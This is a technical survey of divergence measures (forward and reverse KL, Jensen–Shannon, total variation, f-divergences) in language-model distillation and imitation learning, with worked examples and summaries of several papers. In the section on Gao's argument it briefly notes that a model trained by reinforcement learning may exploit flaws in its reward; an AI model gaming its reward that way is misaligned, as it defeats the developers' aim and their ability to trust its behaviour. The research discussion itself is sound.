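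Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, reject the label "mode-seeking" for language models. The usual bell-curve illustration gives the student only one peak, but a softmax over tokens can have as many peaks as the teacher. They prove that forward and reverse KL have the same solution if every logit can move freely. The derivative of reverse KL is zero for every token only if log(q_j/p_j) equals the KL for every token, where q_j is the student's probability and p_j the teacher's. The ratio q_j/p_j is then the same for every token, and since both distributions sum to one, it must be 1.

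In toy runs by Wu and colleagues, models trained with forward KL and reverse KL both matched the teacher's distribution within 250 epochs (passes over the data). Early in training, forward KL better fitted the tokens the teacher considered likely (the head of the distribution), while reverse KL better fitted the unlikely ones (the tail). They trained their language models for only 10 or 20 epochs, so they combined the two losses, giving more weight to forward KL when the head fitted worse and to reverse KL when the tail did.

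Reverse KL can quickly remove excess probability from the tail but is slow to restore missing probability, which reconciles their finding about the tail with the weak correction of rare tokens. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of one in a thousand and the teacher gives it one in a million. If the overall KL is small, the gradient of reverse KL pushes the token down about seven times as hard as that of forward KL. If the two probabilities are swapped, it pushes the token up only about 1/145 as hard.

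Luong and colleagues reply that the proof assumes the student can match its teacher and trains long enough to do so. In their toy runs with 1,000 tokens, forward and reverse KL both came close to the teacher by epoch 300. With 50,000 tokens, reverse KL was much closer to the teacher than forward KL at that point. Their distilled language models also differed in average confidence, which was 0.91 under reverse KL, higher than the teacher's, and 0.75 under forward KL.

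To explain the overconfidence, Luong and colleagues pick out one token m, the target, and split reverse KL into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = KL between (q_m, 1−q_m) and (p_m, 1−p_m) + (1−q_m) D

The KL on the right measures how far the student's probability for the target is from the teacher's. D is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over the other tokens, each rescaled to sum to one. A student can reduce the last term, (1−q_m)D, either by lowering D or by raising q_m. This term contributes −q_m(1−q_m)D to the derivative for the target's logit, so gradient descent on it raises that logit whenever the student's distribution over the other tokens differs from the teacher's.

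Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the student gives them (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The student already matches the teacher on the first token, the target, so the derivative of forward KL with respect to the target's logit is zero. The derivative of reverse KL is −0.13, so training raises the target's probability above the teacher's. If the student can't correct the split between the other two tokens, the target's probability settles at 0.72, where its odds are e^D times the teacher's. Here D = 0.55 is the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's distributions over the other two tokens, each renormalized to sum to one.

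The formula holds for any choice of target token, so it doesn't imply overconfidence in general. The push it describes raises confidence when the target is already likely, but spreads probability out when the target is unlikely. Luong and colleagues tested their explanation by replacing the factor 1−q_m with a constant, which removes the push. In a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 student, this raised the average ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers from 19.3 to 20.8. But it recovered only about a seventh of the word-pair variety that reverse KL had lost relative to forward KL, so the push is probably not the main cause of that loss.

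### When reverse KL spreads probability

Zucchet and Linderman trained a student to convergence with reverse KL in a toy model. As they added contexts or made the teacher more diffuse, the student's entropy jumped from below the teacher's to above it. This happens because the surprise of a teacher that gives many tokens similar probabilities varies little from token to token, so the entropy term dominates. The three-answer example switches for the same reason when C becomes more common.

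Zucchet and Linderman prove this for the extreme case of a nearly uniform teacher. Both KLs then reduce to the same squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits. With 128 numbers describing each context and n contexts sharing the weights, the student can reproduce only a fraction 128/n of the squared size of the teacher's logits. Its own logits come out smaller, which makes its distribution flatter. For the toy vocabulary of 64 tokens, the extra entropy is approximately

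(1 − 128/n) (log 64 − H(p))

With 2,048 contexts and a teacher perplexity of 60, this gives the student a perplexity of about 63.7. The formula doesn't predict where the switch from lower to higher entropy occurs.

Reverse KL also has no counterpart to the identity between entropy and training loss. The same rescaling argument shows only that, on average, the student's log probabilities for its own outputs vary no more than the teacher's log probabilities for those outputs. This doesn't determine the student's entropy, because its log probabilities have no variation whether it is certain of one token or spreads probability evenly over all 64.

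Zucchet and Linderman distilled real language models with reverse KL and saw no average increase in entropy. They expect entropy to increase after some prefixes, most likely those with many possible continuations, but haven't shown this directly.

Most of these claims are compatible, because Wu and colleagues describe a student that can match its teacher, while Luong and colleagues describe one way a student too limited to do so becomes overconfident. Wu and colleagues overstate their result when they say that mode-seeking doesn't occur in language-model distillation, since their proof doesn't cover limited students. Luong and colleagues' claim that reverse KL systematically lowers entropy is also too broad, because the toy model has exceptions.

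### An entropy bonus from samples alone

Li and colleagues offer a partial way around reverse KL's need for the demonstrator's probabilities. Their method, GEM (short for Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), adds a second distribution g, which acts as the model's opponent in a game. The model tries to give high probability to the demonstrator's outputs and low probability to outputs drawn from g. The opponent chooses g to maximise

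Σ g(y) log q(y) + β H(g)

The best choice of g is proportional to q^(1/β). When β is below 1, g is a sharpened copy of the model's distribution q, and computing it requires only the model's logits, not a second network. The derivative for the model's logit z_j is g_j − p_j, which can be estimated from training samples alone, as with cross-entropy. The game reaches equilibrium when g = p, which makes q proportional to p^β, a flattened version of the demonstrator's distribution p.

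Now consider reverse KL with an extra reward γ for entropy:

KL(q‖p) − γH(q) = −Σ q(y) log p(y) − (1+γ) H(q)

This is lowest when q is proportional to p^(1/(1+γ)), so it has the same solution as the game when β = 1/(1+γ). Li and colleagues used β = 0.7, which would turn a demonstrator's probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) into roughly (0.82, 0.18). At β = 1, the opponent is identical to the model and GEM becomes ordinary cross-entropy training. Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy of 0.76 after fine-tuning with GEM, compared with 0.42 after fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

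GEM's equivalence with reverse KL holds only at the exact solution. Before training reaches it, GEM's gradient is β times the gradient of the sharpened copy's cross-entropy, so the method fits that copy to the demonstrator by forward KL. If the model can't represent the solution, the sharpened copy makes the errors typical of forward KL, including having more entropy on average than the demonstrator.

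## Jensen-Shannon, total variation and the wider family

Forward KL puts an infinite penalty on omission, and reverse KL puts one on invention. Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and several others put a finite penalty on both errors. All of these, including the two KLs, belong to the family of f-divergences.

### One formula for the family

An f-divergence has the form

D_f(p‖q) = Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y))

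where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio u = p(y)/q(y) is above 1 for outputs the model gives too rarely and below 1 for outputs it gives too often, and f sets how much each ratio adds to the total.

The formula needs an extra rule when the model never gives y, because the ratio is then infinite. Under the usual rule, stated in *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026), y then adds p(y) times the limit of f(u)/u as u grows. This limit is the penalty per unit of demonstrator probability on outputs the model never gives. When the demonstrator never gives y, it adds q(y) f(0), so f(0) is the penalty per unit of model probability on outputs the demonstrator never gives.

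| Divergence | f(u) | Cost of missed probability | Cost of invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | infinite | 0 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | 0 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon (JS) | ½[u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2)] | ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 | ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 |
| Total variation (TV) | ½\|u − 1\| | ½ | ½ |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√u − 1)² | ½ | ½ |

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the equal mixture of p and q. Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. Squared Hellinger, which appears mostly in theory about long sequences, is half the sum of (√p − √q)². All three reach their maximum when the model and the demonstrator have no outputs in common, which is log 2 for JS and 1 for the other two.

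### What the two costs predict

JS, TV and squared Hellinger stay the same when p and q swap places, so they penalize omission and invention equally. The table below compares a model that drops a tenth of the demonstrator's outputs with one that gives a tenth of its own probability to stray outputs. Both copy everything else in proportion. The last column shows how strongly training pushes up B's logit in the earlier example, where the demonstrator answers B one time in ten and the model gives B one chance in a million.

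| Divergence | Drops a tenth | Invents a tenth | Upward push on B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| Reverse KL | 0.105 | infinite | 0.000012 |
| JS | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.0000054 |
| TV | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.00016 |

The penalties correctly predict the result of a small experiment by Ke and colleagues. Their demonstrator takes actions a and b equally often, and the learner must always take a, always take b, or follow a mixture that includes a third action, c, which the demonstrator never takes. Reverse KL favours always taking a, and forward KL favours the mixture. Always taking a misses half of what the demonstrator does, so by symmetry JS favours the mixture as long as it takes c less than half the time. A finite penalty for actions the demonstrator never takes therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. In a small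 grid world where the demonstrator used two routes, minimising either JS or forward KL selected a policy that mixed them, which Ke and colleagues consider unsafe.

Either cost can mislead when taken alone, though. Adding c(u − 1) to f leaves every divergence unchanged, because p and q both sum to one, but it raises the cost of missed probability by c and lowers the cost of invented probability by c. Only the sum of the two costs does not depend on how f is written. Forward KL, for example, has an invention cost of 0 with f(u) = u log u and 1 with f(u) = u log u − u + 1. The second version gives a better idea of the 0.105 in the table.

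The penalties are also a poor guide to how fast a model recovers an output it has nearly lost. Song and Zheng show that, in general, training on the model's own samples gives an output a reward of u f′(u) − f(u), where u is the target's probability for the output divided by the model's. Apart from constants, this is u for forward KL, log u for reverse KL, ½ log(1+u) for JS and ½√u for squared Hellinger. For TV it is ½ if u is above 1 and −½ if it is below. As with reverse KL, the push on a token's logit is the model's probability for that token times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Of these divergences, only forward KL has a reward that grows fast enough to keep the push from vanishing as the probability shrinks.

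JS therefore restores rare tokens about as weakly as reverse KL does, even though reverse KL has no direct penalty for missing them. Squared Hellinger and TV have identical penalties, yet in the example squared Hellinger pushes B up about 160 times as hard as TV does.

### Agreement close to the demonstrator

The near-agreement of the two KLs close to the demonstrator extends to every smooth f. When every ratio is close to 1, write u = 1 + δ and expand f around 1:

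f(1+δ) ≈ f′(1) δ + ½ f″(1) δ²

Averaged over q, the first term vanishes, because q times δ is p − q, which sums to zero. What remains is

D_f(p‖q) ≈ ½ f″(1) Σ (p(y) − q(y))²/q(y)

The sum is the same for every smooth f, so when the model is close to the demonstrator, these divergences differ only by the constant f″(1), which is 1 for both KLs and ¼ for JS and squared Hellinger. In the earlier example of a demonstrator at (0.9, 0.1) and a model at (0.89, 0.11), both KLs are about 0.0005, while JS and squared Hellinger are about 0.00013. Adam largely cancels such differences in scale.

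The agreement requires a small relative error on every token, and Zucchet and Linderman warn that a small KL doesn't ensure this. Suppose the demonstrator uses a token one time in ten thousand and the model gives it a probability of one in a million. If the model gets the relative probabilities of all the other tokens right, forward KL is only 0.0004, but it pushes on that token over 20 times as hard as reverse KL does.

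TV is the exception because ½|u − 1| has a corner at u = 1, where it has no second derivative. In the example above, TV is 0.01. Halving the gap between model and demonstrator halves TV but cuts the smooth divergences to about a quarter. TV's gradient also stays the same size as the gap closes, so training with a fixed step size overshoots.

The corner in TV also changes the best compromise. Suppose a model can't tell three equally common prefixes apart, and the demonstrator produces B after them 10%, 10% and 50% of the time. Minimising forward KL gives B the average probability, 23%, while minimising TV gives it the median, 10%, which is the same as it would get without the third prefix.

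### Training with a discriminator

JS and TV both measure how well a classifier can tell the model's outputs from the demonstrator's. On an equal mix of the two, the most accurate classifier is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If the demonstrator answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the model answers each half the time, TV is 0.4. The most accurate classifier then attributes every A to the demonstrator and every B to the model, and is right 70% of the time. JS equals log 2 minus the lowest average log loss any classifier can reach on the same mix.

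This is why a discriminator's success can serve as an estimate of the divergence. The general version starts from the fact that a convex curve lies above all its tangent lines. The tangent with slope t has the equation tu − f*(t), where f*(t) is whatever constant makes the line touch the curve. Choosing a slope T(y) for each output, multiplying by q(y) and summing gives the variational bound:

D_f(p‖q) ≥ Σ p(y) T(y) − Σ q(y) f*(T(y))

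The first sum averages over the demonstrator's samples and the second over the model's, so neither requires knowing p. The two sides are equal when T(y) = f′(p(y)/q(y)). In practice, a neural network supplies T, and training alternates between adjusting that network to raise the bound and adjusting the model to lower the bound.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce images by training a generator against a discriminator, using an objective related to JS. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) applies the idea to robots. Its discriminator judges pairs of situations and actions, and reinforcement learning trains the robot to make its pairs look like the expert's. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019), this minimises JS between the robot's and the expert's distributions of pairs, minus an entropy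 bonus.

GAIL and AIRL, a related method that minimises reverse KL, need far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning, which minimises forward KL in the situations the expert visited. To test whether the divergence was responsible, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a method that uses a discriminator to minimise forward KL and tried it on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations of a running robot called HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and the new method 7,924. They conclude that the gain comes from matching the situations the expert visits, whichever direction of KL is used.

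However, the new method is an imperfect substitute for forward KL. Its reward, −u log u, averages to minus the forward KL, but the reward rule above gives u instead, because the ratio changes as the model learns. DAgger provides stronger support. This older method keeps behavioural cloning's loss but asks the expert what to do in situations the learner reached. With 32 demonstrations, DAgger scored 8,418 and AIRL scored 8,347. Each robot's demonstrations came from a single trained policy, so the experiment didn't test what happens when experts have several competing habits.

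A discriminator for TV is hard to train because its optimal output T jumps from −½ to ½ where u crosses 1, and networks that approximate this jump have almost no gradient away from it. Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows*, avoid this by training the discriminator on a smoother divergence, estimating the ratio p/q from the discriminator, and using that ratio in the loss they want to optimize.

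### Weighted JS and skewed KL

When the teacher's probabilities are available, a developer can compute JS directly, and can also weight its two halves unequally. With a weight λ between 0 and 1 and a mixture m = λp + (1−λ)q, the weighted version is

JS_λ = λ KL(p‖m) + (1−λ) KL(q‖m)

At λ = ½ this is ordinary JS. Dividing by λ and letting λ approach 0 gives forward KL, while dividing by 1−λ and letting λ approach 1 gives reverse KL. Agarwal and colleagues used this family in generalised knowledge distillation (2024). Song and Zheng describe that method as letting the developer choose the divergence separately from the share of training text that the student writes.

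Even when the weight λ is close to 0, the penalty for missed probability is finite, unlike in forward KL. After division by λ, the penalty per unit of missed probability is log(1/λ), which is 2.3 at λ = 0.1, only 4.6 at λ = 0.01, and infinite only in the limit as λ goes to 0.

Zucchet and Linderman trained their toy model with 21 values of the weight λ, from 0.001 to 0.99. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly as λ rose. At convergence, it was above the teacher's for low values of λ, then dropped abruptly as λ increased. The value at which it dropped depended on the task, and students with higher weights needed more contexts or a more diffuse teacher to end up with more entropy than the teacher. A developer who picks a weight from short runs may therefore see a quite different effect in a long one.

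They looked for the same jump in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained for 500 steps on school mathematics problems. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that was shown a correct solution. Entropy ended far above its starting value under forward KL (weight 0) and below it at weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The largest gap was between weights 0 and 0.25, which is consistent with a jump there, but five weights with one run each are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. Each run also trained on different text, because the student generated its own.

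DistiLLM, another distillation method from 2024, keeps only one KL and mixes some of the teacher into its second argument:

KL(p‖αp + (1−α)q)

Since the mixture always contains a share α of p, the log ratio can't exceed log(1/α), so skewed KL avoids the extreme values that make forward KL unstable. For the model that gives B one chance in a million, α = 0.1 lowers the loss from 1.06 to 0.14. But it also lowers the push on B's logit from 0.1 to about 0.000008, and the push doesn't reach nearly half of forward KL's until the model gives B about 1%. Song and Zheng recognise this conflict between limiting extreme updates and restoring missing outputs. A successor, DistiLLM-2, adjusts α during training and uses the forward form on the teacher's answers and the reverse form on the student's.

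### Approximating total variation from text

In *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023), Ji, Ke and colleagues wanted to train with TV because it is robust to outliers. Ordinary training text includes flawed examples, such as news summaries with invented details, and cross-entropy makes a model fit these along with the rest.

Computing TV requires the demonstrator's probabilities, but a text shows only the tokens that were chosen. Measuring TV against each observed token instead gives the wrong optimum. If the demonstrator answers A nine times in ten and B otherwise, nine samples are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). The average TV to these samples is smallest at their median, (1, 0), so the best model would always answer A. Ji and colleagues show that this sampled version is an upper bound on TV, but the model that minimises the bound isn't the one that minimises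 TV.

Their method, TaiLr, softens the target by mixing a share γ of the observed token with a share 1−γ of the model's own distribution. The result is cross-entropy in which each token's loss has the weight

q/(γ + (1−γ)q)

where q is the model's probability for the observed token. Training holds the weight fixed when it computes the gradient. At γ = 0 every weight is 1, which is ordinary cross-entropy. As γ rises, tokens that surprise the model count for less.

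Under this loss, even a model capable of matching the demonstrator exactly won't do so. If the demonstrator gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, training with γ = 0.1 settles at about 98.9% A and 1.1% B. If the demonstrator gives B less than 9% of the time, the model stops giving it. Ji and colleagues set a minimum weight to protect early training, which would reduce this effect. At γ = 0.00001, only very rare tokens lose much weight. TaiLr is therefore better evidence about ignoring surprising tokens than about TV itself.

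In a controlled test of TaiLr, the demonstrator was a small network trained on image captions, so the demonstrator's probabilities were known. TaiLr lowered the perplexity of the student's text under the demonstrator from 31.6 to 26.9. Perplexity on fresh demonstrator text hardly changed, and the overlap among the student's samples fell from 33.3 to 28.9, so trimming the tail did not measurably reduce variety here. On real text, TaiLr raised the BLEU score for German–English translation from 34.3 to 35.1 and ROUGE-L for news summaries from 35.7 to 36.2. For stories, it raised MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, from 56.4 to 64.6.

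These gains depended on tuning γ. The best value was around 0.1 for translation but around 0.00001 for stories, where results got worse quickly as γ approached 1. Ji and colleagues relate the difference to entropy, since a story can continue in many more ways than a translation. When many tokens are acceptable, even a good model gives each a low probability, and a large γ would discount them as if they were mistakes.

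### Validity and coverage as a continuous trade-off

Verine and colleagues break any smooth f-divergence into simpler pieces, each of which counts errors beyond a single threshold. For a threshold r of 1 or more, their precision-recall divergence is

D_r = Σ max(q(y) − r p(y), 0)

This counts only outputs that the model gives more than r times as often as the demonstrator. With a large r, the divergence therefore measures validity, because only gross overproduction adds to it. For r below 1, the terms become max(r p(y) − q(y), 0), which count only outputs that the model gives less than r times as often as the demonstrator. With a small r, the divergence therefore measures coverage. At r = 1, it is TV.

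Every f-divergence with a smooth f is a weighted sum of these pieces over all thresholds, with weight f″(1/r)/r³ at threshold r. The weights are 1/r² for forward KL and 1/r for reverse KL, so forward KL gives relatively more weight to coverage. When the demonstrator's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the model's are (0.5, 0.5), thresholds above 1 account for 65% of forward KL's 0.368 and 79% of reverse KL's 0.511.

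JS has the weight 1/(2r(1+r)), which is about half of reverse KL's weight for small r and about half of forward KL's for large r. At each extreme, this is about half of the smaller KL weight, so JS penalizes both near-omissions and gross inventions lightly. Squared Hellinger's weight is 1/(4r^1.5), so its power of r lies between those of reverse KL (1/r) and forward KL (1/r^2).

A developer can also train on a single threshold. Verine and colleagues trained the image generator BigGAN this way on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They measured precision as the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall as the share of real images that resemble generated ones. The standard model had 86.5% precision and 65.7% recall. Training at r = 0.1 lowered precision to 81.8% and raised recall to 74.6%, while training at r = 20 raised precision to 90.0% and lowered recall to 21.8%.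 Results between these settings were uneven, and at r = 10 the model was worse than the standard one on both measures, with 84.1% precision and 39.3% recall. Researchers have since tested precision-recall losses on language models.

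## When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

A model can fall short of its demonstrator because it is too simple, lacks information the demonstrator had, or can't do what the demonstrator did. The examples below are constructed unless a source is named. They are small enough that one can calculate which imperfect copy each divergence selects.

### One bell curve for two habits

Suppose a demonstrator picks a number, such as a steering angle. Half the time the number comes from a bell curve centred on −3, and half the time from one centred on 3, each with a variance of 1. The model is a single bell curve whose mean μ and variance σ² can be anything. Song and Zheng use a similar example to illustrate the two KL divergences.

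For a bell curve,

−log q(y) = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The average of this over the demonstrator's numbers depends only on their mean and variance, and it is smallest when the model matches both. Here the mean is 0 and the variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each hump and 9 from the squared distance between each hump and the centre. The forward-KL model is therefore densest at 0, where its density is about 28 times the demonstrator's. It puts 25% of its numbers between −1 and 1, while the demonstrator puts 2.3% there.

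Reverse KL has no such simple solution, but a numerical search puts the model close to one hump or the other. If the model copies one hump exactly, the demonstrator's density is about half the model's wherever the model puts most of its probability. The log ratio there is about log 2, so ignoring the other hump gives a reverse KL of only about 0.69.

| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
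| Mean 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 8.31 | 0.69 |

The forward-KL model also satisfies the entropy identity for softmax models. Its entropy (2.57) equals the demonstrator's entropy (2.11) plus the remaining divergence (0.46).

The two KLs centre the model in different places only if the humps are far enough apart. With humps at −1 and 1, the demonstrator's distribution has a single peak at 0, and reverse KL centres the model there too. With humps at −3 and 3, the best bell curve centred at 0 has a reverse KL of 0.84, and copying one of the humps gives a lower value.

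In a language model, lack of capacity takes a different form, because the same weights have to serve every prefix, as in Zucchet and Linderman's toy model. A student with limited capacity can also learn better from a weaker teacher. Song and Zheng describe scaling experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which students of a fixed size trained on a fixed number of tokens. Improving the teacher lowered the student's loss on held-out text up to a point, then raised it. Longer training changed which teacher was best, so the students' limits depended on their training budget as well as their size.

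### Two prompts the model cannot tell apart

Now suppose the model has plenty of capacity but lacks a fact. Two prompts are equally common, and the right answer is A to one and B to the other. The demonstrator knows which is which, but the model can't tell the prompts apart, so it has to give the same distribution q after both.

| | A | B | "I am not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator after prompt 1 (p₁) | 0.8999 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
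| Demonstrator after prompt 2 (p₂) | 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 0.1 |

Write p̄ for the ordinary average of p₁ and p₂. The average forward KL splits into a part that the model can change and a part that it can't:

½ KL(p₁‖q) + ½ KL(p₂‖q) = ½ KL(p₁‖p̄) + ½ KL(p₂‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

Only the last term contains q, and it is zero when q = p̄. The forward-KL model therefore answers A 45% of the time, B 45% of the time and "I am not sure" 10% of the time. The other two terms add up to 0.62, a loss that training cannot remove.

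For reverse KL, the logarithms of p₁ and p₂ are averaged instead:

½ KL(q‖p₁) + ½ KL(q‖p₂) = Σ q log [q/√(p₁p₂)] = KL(q‖g) − log Z

Here g is the geometric mean √(p₁p₂) divided by its total, Z, so that it sums to one. The minimum is at q = g. The geometric mean is √(0.8999 × 0.0001), or 0.0095, for both A and B, and 0.1 for "I am not sure". The total is 0.119, so the model answers "I am not sure" 84% of the time. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives both rules for any number of contexts that the student can't see.

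The other divergences have no equally simple formula, but a direct calculation gives their best models:

| Divergence | A | B | "I am not sure" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| Reverse KL | 8% | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| JS | 43% | 43% | 13% | 43% |
| TV | any split of 90% | any split of 90% | 10% | 45% |

TV is the same whether the model nearly always guesses A, nearly always guesses B or mixes them, as long as each answer's probability stays between 0.01% and 89.99%. This is because moving probability from A to B takes the model further from p₁ and closer to p₂ by the same amount.

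Forward KL thus produces a model that guesses as often, and as confidently, as the demonstrator gives the right answer. Reverse KL produces one that prefers answers the demonstrator might give to either prompt. It gives A little probability, even though A is a normal answer to prompt 1, because it multiplies the demonstrator's probabilities for the two prompts, and the one for prompt 2 is tiny. *DemoPSD (2026)* uses this property of products to build training targets from a teacher that is given extra information and a student that isn't. It multiplies powers of their distributions, so a token gets substantial probability in the target only if both models give it reasonable probability.

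### How much doubt reverse KL produces

The 84% comes from the demonstrator's habits as well as from the model's ignorance. If r is the demonstrator's probability for the right answer, w for the wrong one and u for "I am not sure", the reverse-KL model says it is not sure with probability

u / (u + 2√(rw))

The model's rate of saying "I am not sure" varies with the demonstrator's behavior, even when the model has equally little information. With u still at 10%, the rate falls from 84% to 35% if the demonstrator makes mistakes 1% of the time instead of 0.01%. If mistakes stay at 0.01% but the demonstrator says "I am not sure" only once in a thousand answers, the rate falls to 4.8%.

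The contrast is sharper when there are more possible answers. Suppose there are 365 indistinguishable prompts about birthdays, each with a different right answer. The demonstrator again gives the right date 89.99% of the time, says "I am not sure" 10% of the time and spreads the remaining 0.01% over the wrong dates. A model that minimises reverse KL outputs "I am not sure" 99.9% of the time, while one that minimises forward KL still outputs it only 10% of the time and otherwise gives a confident date.

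When some prompts are more common than others, the forward-KL average weights each prompt's distribution by the prompt's frequency, and the reverse-KL product uses the frequencies as exponents. If prompt 1 is three times as common as prompt 2, the forward-KL model answers A 67.5% of the time and says it is not sure 10% of the time. The reverse-KL model answers A 48% of the time, says it is not sure 52% of the time, and hardly ever answers B.

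With only two possible answers, the model has no safe third option to favour. Reverse KL's geometric mean then amounts to averaging the demonstrator's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities), whereas forward KL averages the probabilities. If the demonstrator says yes 90% of the time after one prompt and 10% after the other, both methods give 50%. If the rates are 99% and 50%, forward KL gives 74.5% and reverse KL gives 90.9%, because a near-certain answer has much larger log-odds than an uncertain one. Reverse KL can therefore make a model more decisive than forward KL does, and the same rule applies to refusal rates when the model can only refuse or comply.

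All these figures describe models that have finished training. Because reverse KL corrects rare tokens only weakly, a student that starts out confident may take a long time to reach that finished state. Nguyen and colleagues took 74,653 next-token distributions saved during their experiments and moved nearly all the probability onto the most likely token, leaving the teacher's target unchanged. The reverse-KL gradient shrank to about 1.7% of its original size and the gradient of a weighted JS to 3.5%, while the forward-KL gradient more than doubled.

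The forward-KL loss that training can't remove also doesn't measure harm. Nguyen and colleagues describe a teacher whose hidden context determines only which of two equally good wordings it uses. A student that can't see the context has the same kind of unavoidable loss, but picking a wording at random does no damage. Guessing is harmful in the example above only because A and B can't both be right.

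### Gao's argument about behavioural cloning

In *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021), the AI researcher Leo Gao argues that maximum-likelihood imitation leads models to guess in this way. A human demonstrator may know things that the model doesn't, often from sources the model has never seen. People ask less about what they already know, so a demonstrator with a lot of common sense seldom asks common-sense questions. Behavioural cloning trains the model to ask them just as seldom, even though it knows less and ought to ask more.

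When the model doesn't ask, it still has to predict what the demonstrator would do, and that depends on the missing information. A model that fits the demonstrations as well as it can will average over the possibilities:

P(x) = Σ P(x|h) P(h)

where x is the behaviour, h is the hidden information and P(h) is how likely the model considers each possibility. Drawing a behaviour from P(x) is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random and then behaving like someone who had observed it. The model in effect makes up the missing fact and acts with the confidence of a person who knew it.

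In the two-prompt example, h is the prompt the demonstrator saw. The forward-KL model behaves as if it had picked one of the two prompts at random and then copied the demonstrator's answer to it, including the occasional "I am not sure".

Gao adds that the information needn't be strictly hidden. Suppose a person who is good at mental arithmetic can use a calculator for a small penalty. A model that is worse at arithmetic will copy the person's habits and use the calculator too rarely, although both see the same problem. If the model is better than the person, it will use the calculator too often. Gao considers this excess caution less dangerous, but notes that it wastes resources and can make a model look less capable than it is.

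The equivalence between averaging and guessing is exact, so a larger model or a longer training run can help only by supplying the missing knowledge. Gao therefore expects the problem to persist in superhuman models. In the two-prompt example, the forward-KL model gives A and B equal probabilities, and each is right equally often, so its probabilities fairly reflect the information it has. It is "miscalibrated" only in that it words each answer as confidently as the demonstrator would. The argument also doesn't establish how often demonstrators have knowledge that the model lacks, which is why experiments on unfamiliar facts matter.

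Gao considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. Developers could put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, but people rely on too much unstated knowledge for this to be practical, and nothing would alert them to an omission. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for asking at the right times, since overconfidence and underconfidence both reduce its reward, but the model may exploit flaws in the reward. The usual KL penalty limits that exploitation, but it also discourages improvements in calibration as strongly as any other change. Gao would prefer a penalty that is small for changes that fix calibration and large for other changes, though the post doesn't propose a formula for one.

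Replacing forward KL with reverse KL would cut wrong answers in the two-prompt example from 45% to 8%. Developers can't make that replacement for human text, but they can for a teacher model whose privileged context creates the same gap in knowledge. Even then, the amount of doubt under reverse KL depends on how often the demonstrator errs and hedges, so it would match the harm done by a wrong answer only by coincidence.

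### A robot that can only succeed slowly

In *Against mimicry*, a post on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a robot that can't match the person it learns from. The person shows the robot how to stack blocks, succeeding in about three seconds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile falls over. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can fail just as the person does.

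The robot should stack the blocks slowly, but Christiano points out that by many natural definitions, the best imitation is to fail every time. One such definition measures imitation by the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing on a given trial. Because the person fails 5% of the time and never succeeds slowly, that chance is 5% if the robot always fails, but only 0.25% if the robot succeeds slowly 95% of the time and fails otherwise.

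We calculate the divergences by treating fast success, slow success and failure as three separate outputs. Forward KL is infinite for any robot that never succeeds fast, so for the table we give each such robot a one-in-a-million chance of fast success.

| Divergence | Robot always fails | Robot succeeds slowly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 12.93 | 13.08 |
| Reverse KL | 3.00 | infinite |
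| JS | 0.593 | 0.658 |
| TV | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Nearly all of the forward KL comes from the missing fast successes, and the robot can't reduce that part. The rest depends only on how much probability the robot gives to failure, so failing more often always lowers the forward KL. Reverse KL rules out slow success because the person never does it. If the person stacked slowly once in a million trials, a robot trained with reverse KL would do so about once in 50,000.

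TV stays at 0.95 for any failure rate from 5% to 100%, and rises if the robot fails less than 5% of the time. This qualifies Christiano's claim that always failing makes the robot hardest to distinguish from the person. The best possible classifier, shown one trial, is right 97.5% of the time about either robot in the table. Always failing makes the robot harder to distinguish only on a measure such as JS, which also depends on how sure the classifier can be.

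No other f-divergence would give slow success a higher reward than failure. In training, an output's reward is u f′(u) − f(u), where u = p/q. Because f is convex, this reward never falls as u rises. The person never produces slow success, so its u is 0, and its reward can't be higher than that of failure, which the person sometimes produces.

The underlying problem is that an f-divergence uses only the probabilities of outputs. Swapping the labels on two outputs in both distributions leaves it unchanged, so it can't reflect that slow success is closer to fast success than failure is. If the developer recorded only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the robot could match the person exactly, at 95% and 5%, and every divergence would be zero. But the developer would have to decide beforehand that speed doesn't matter.

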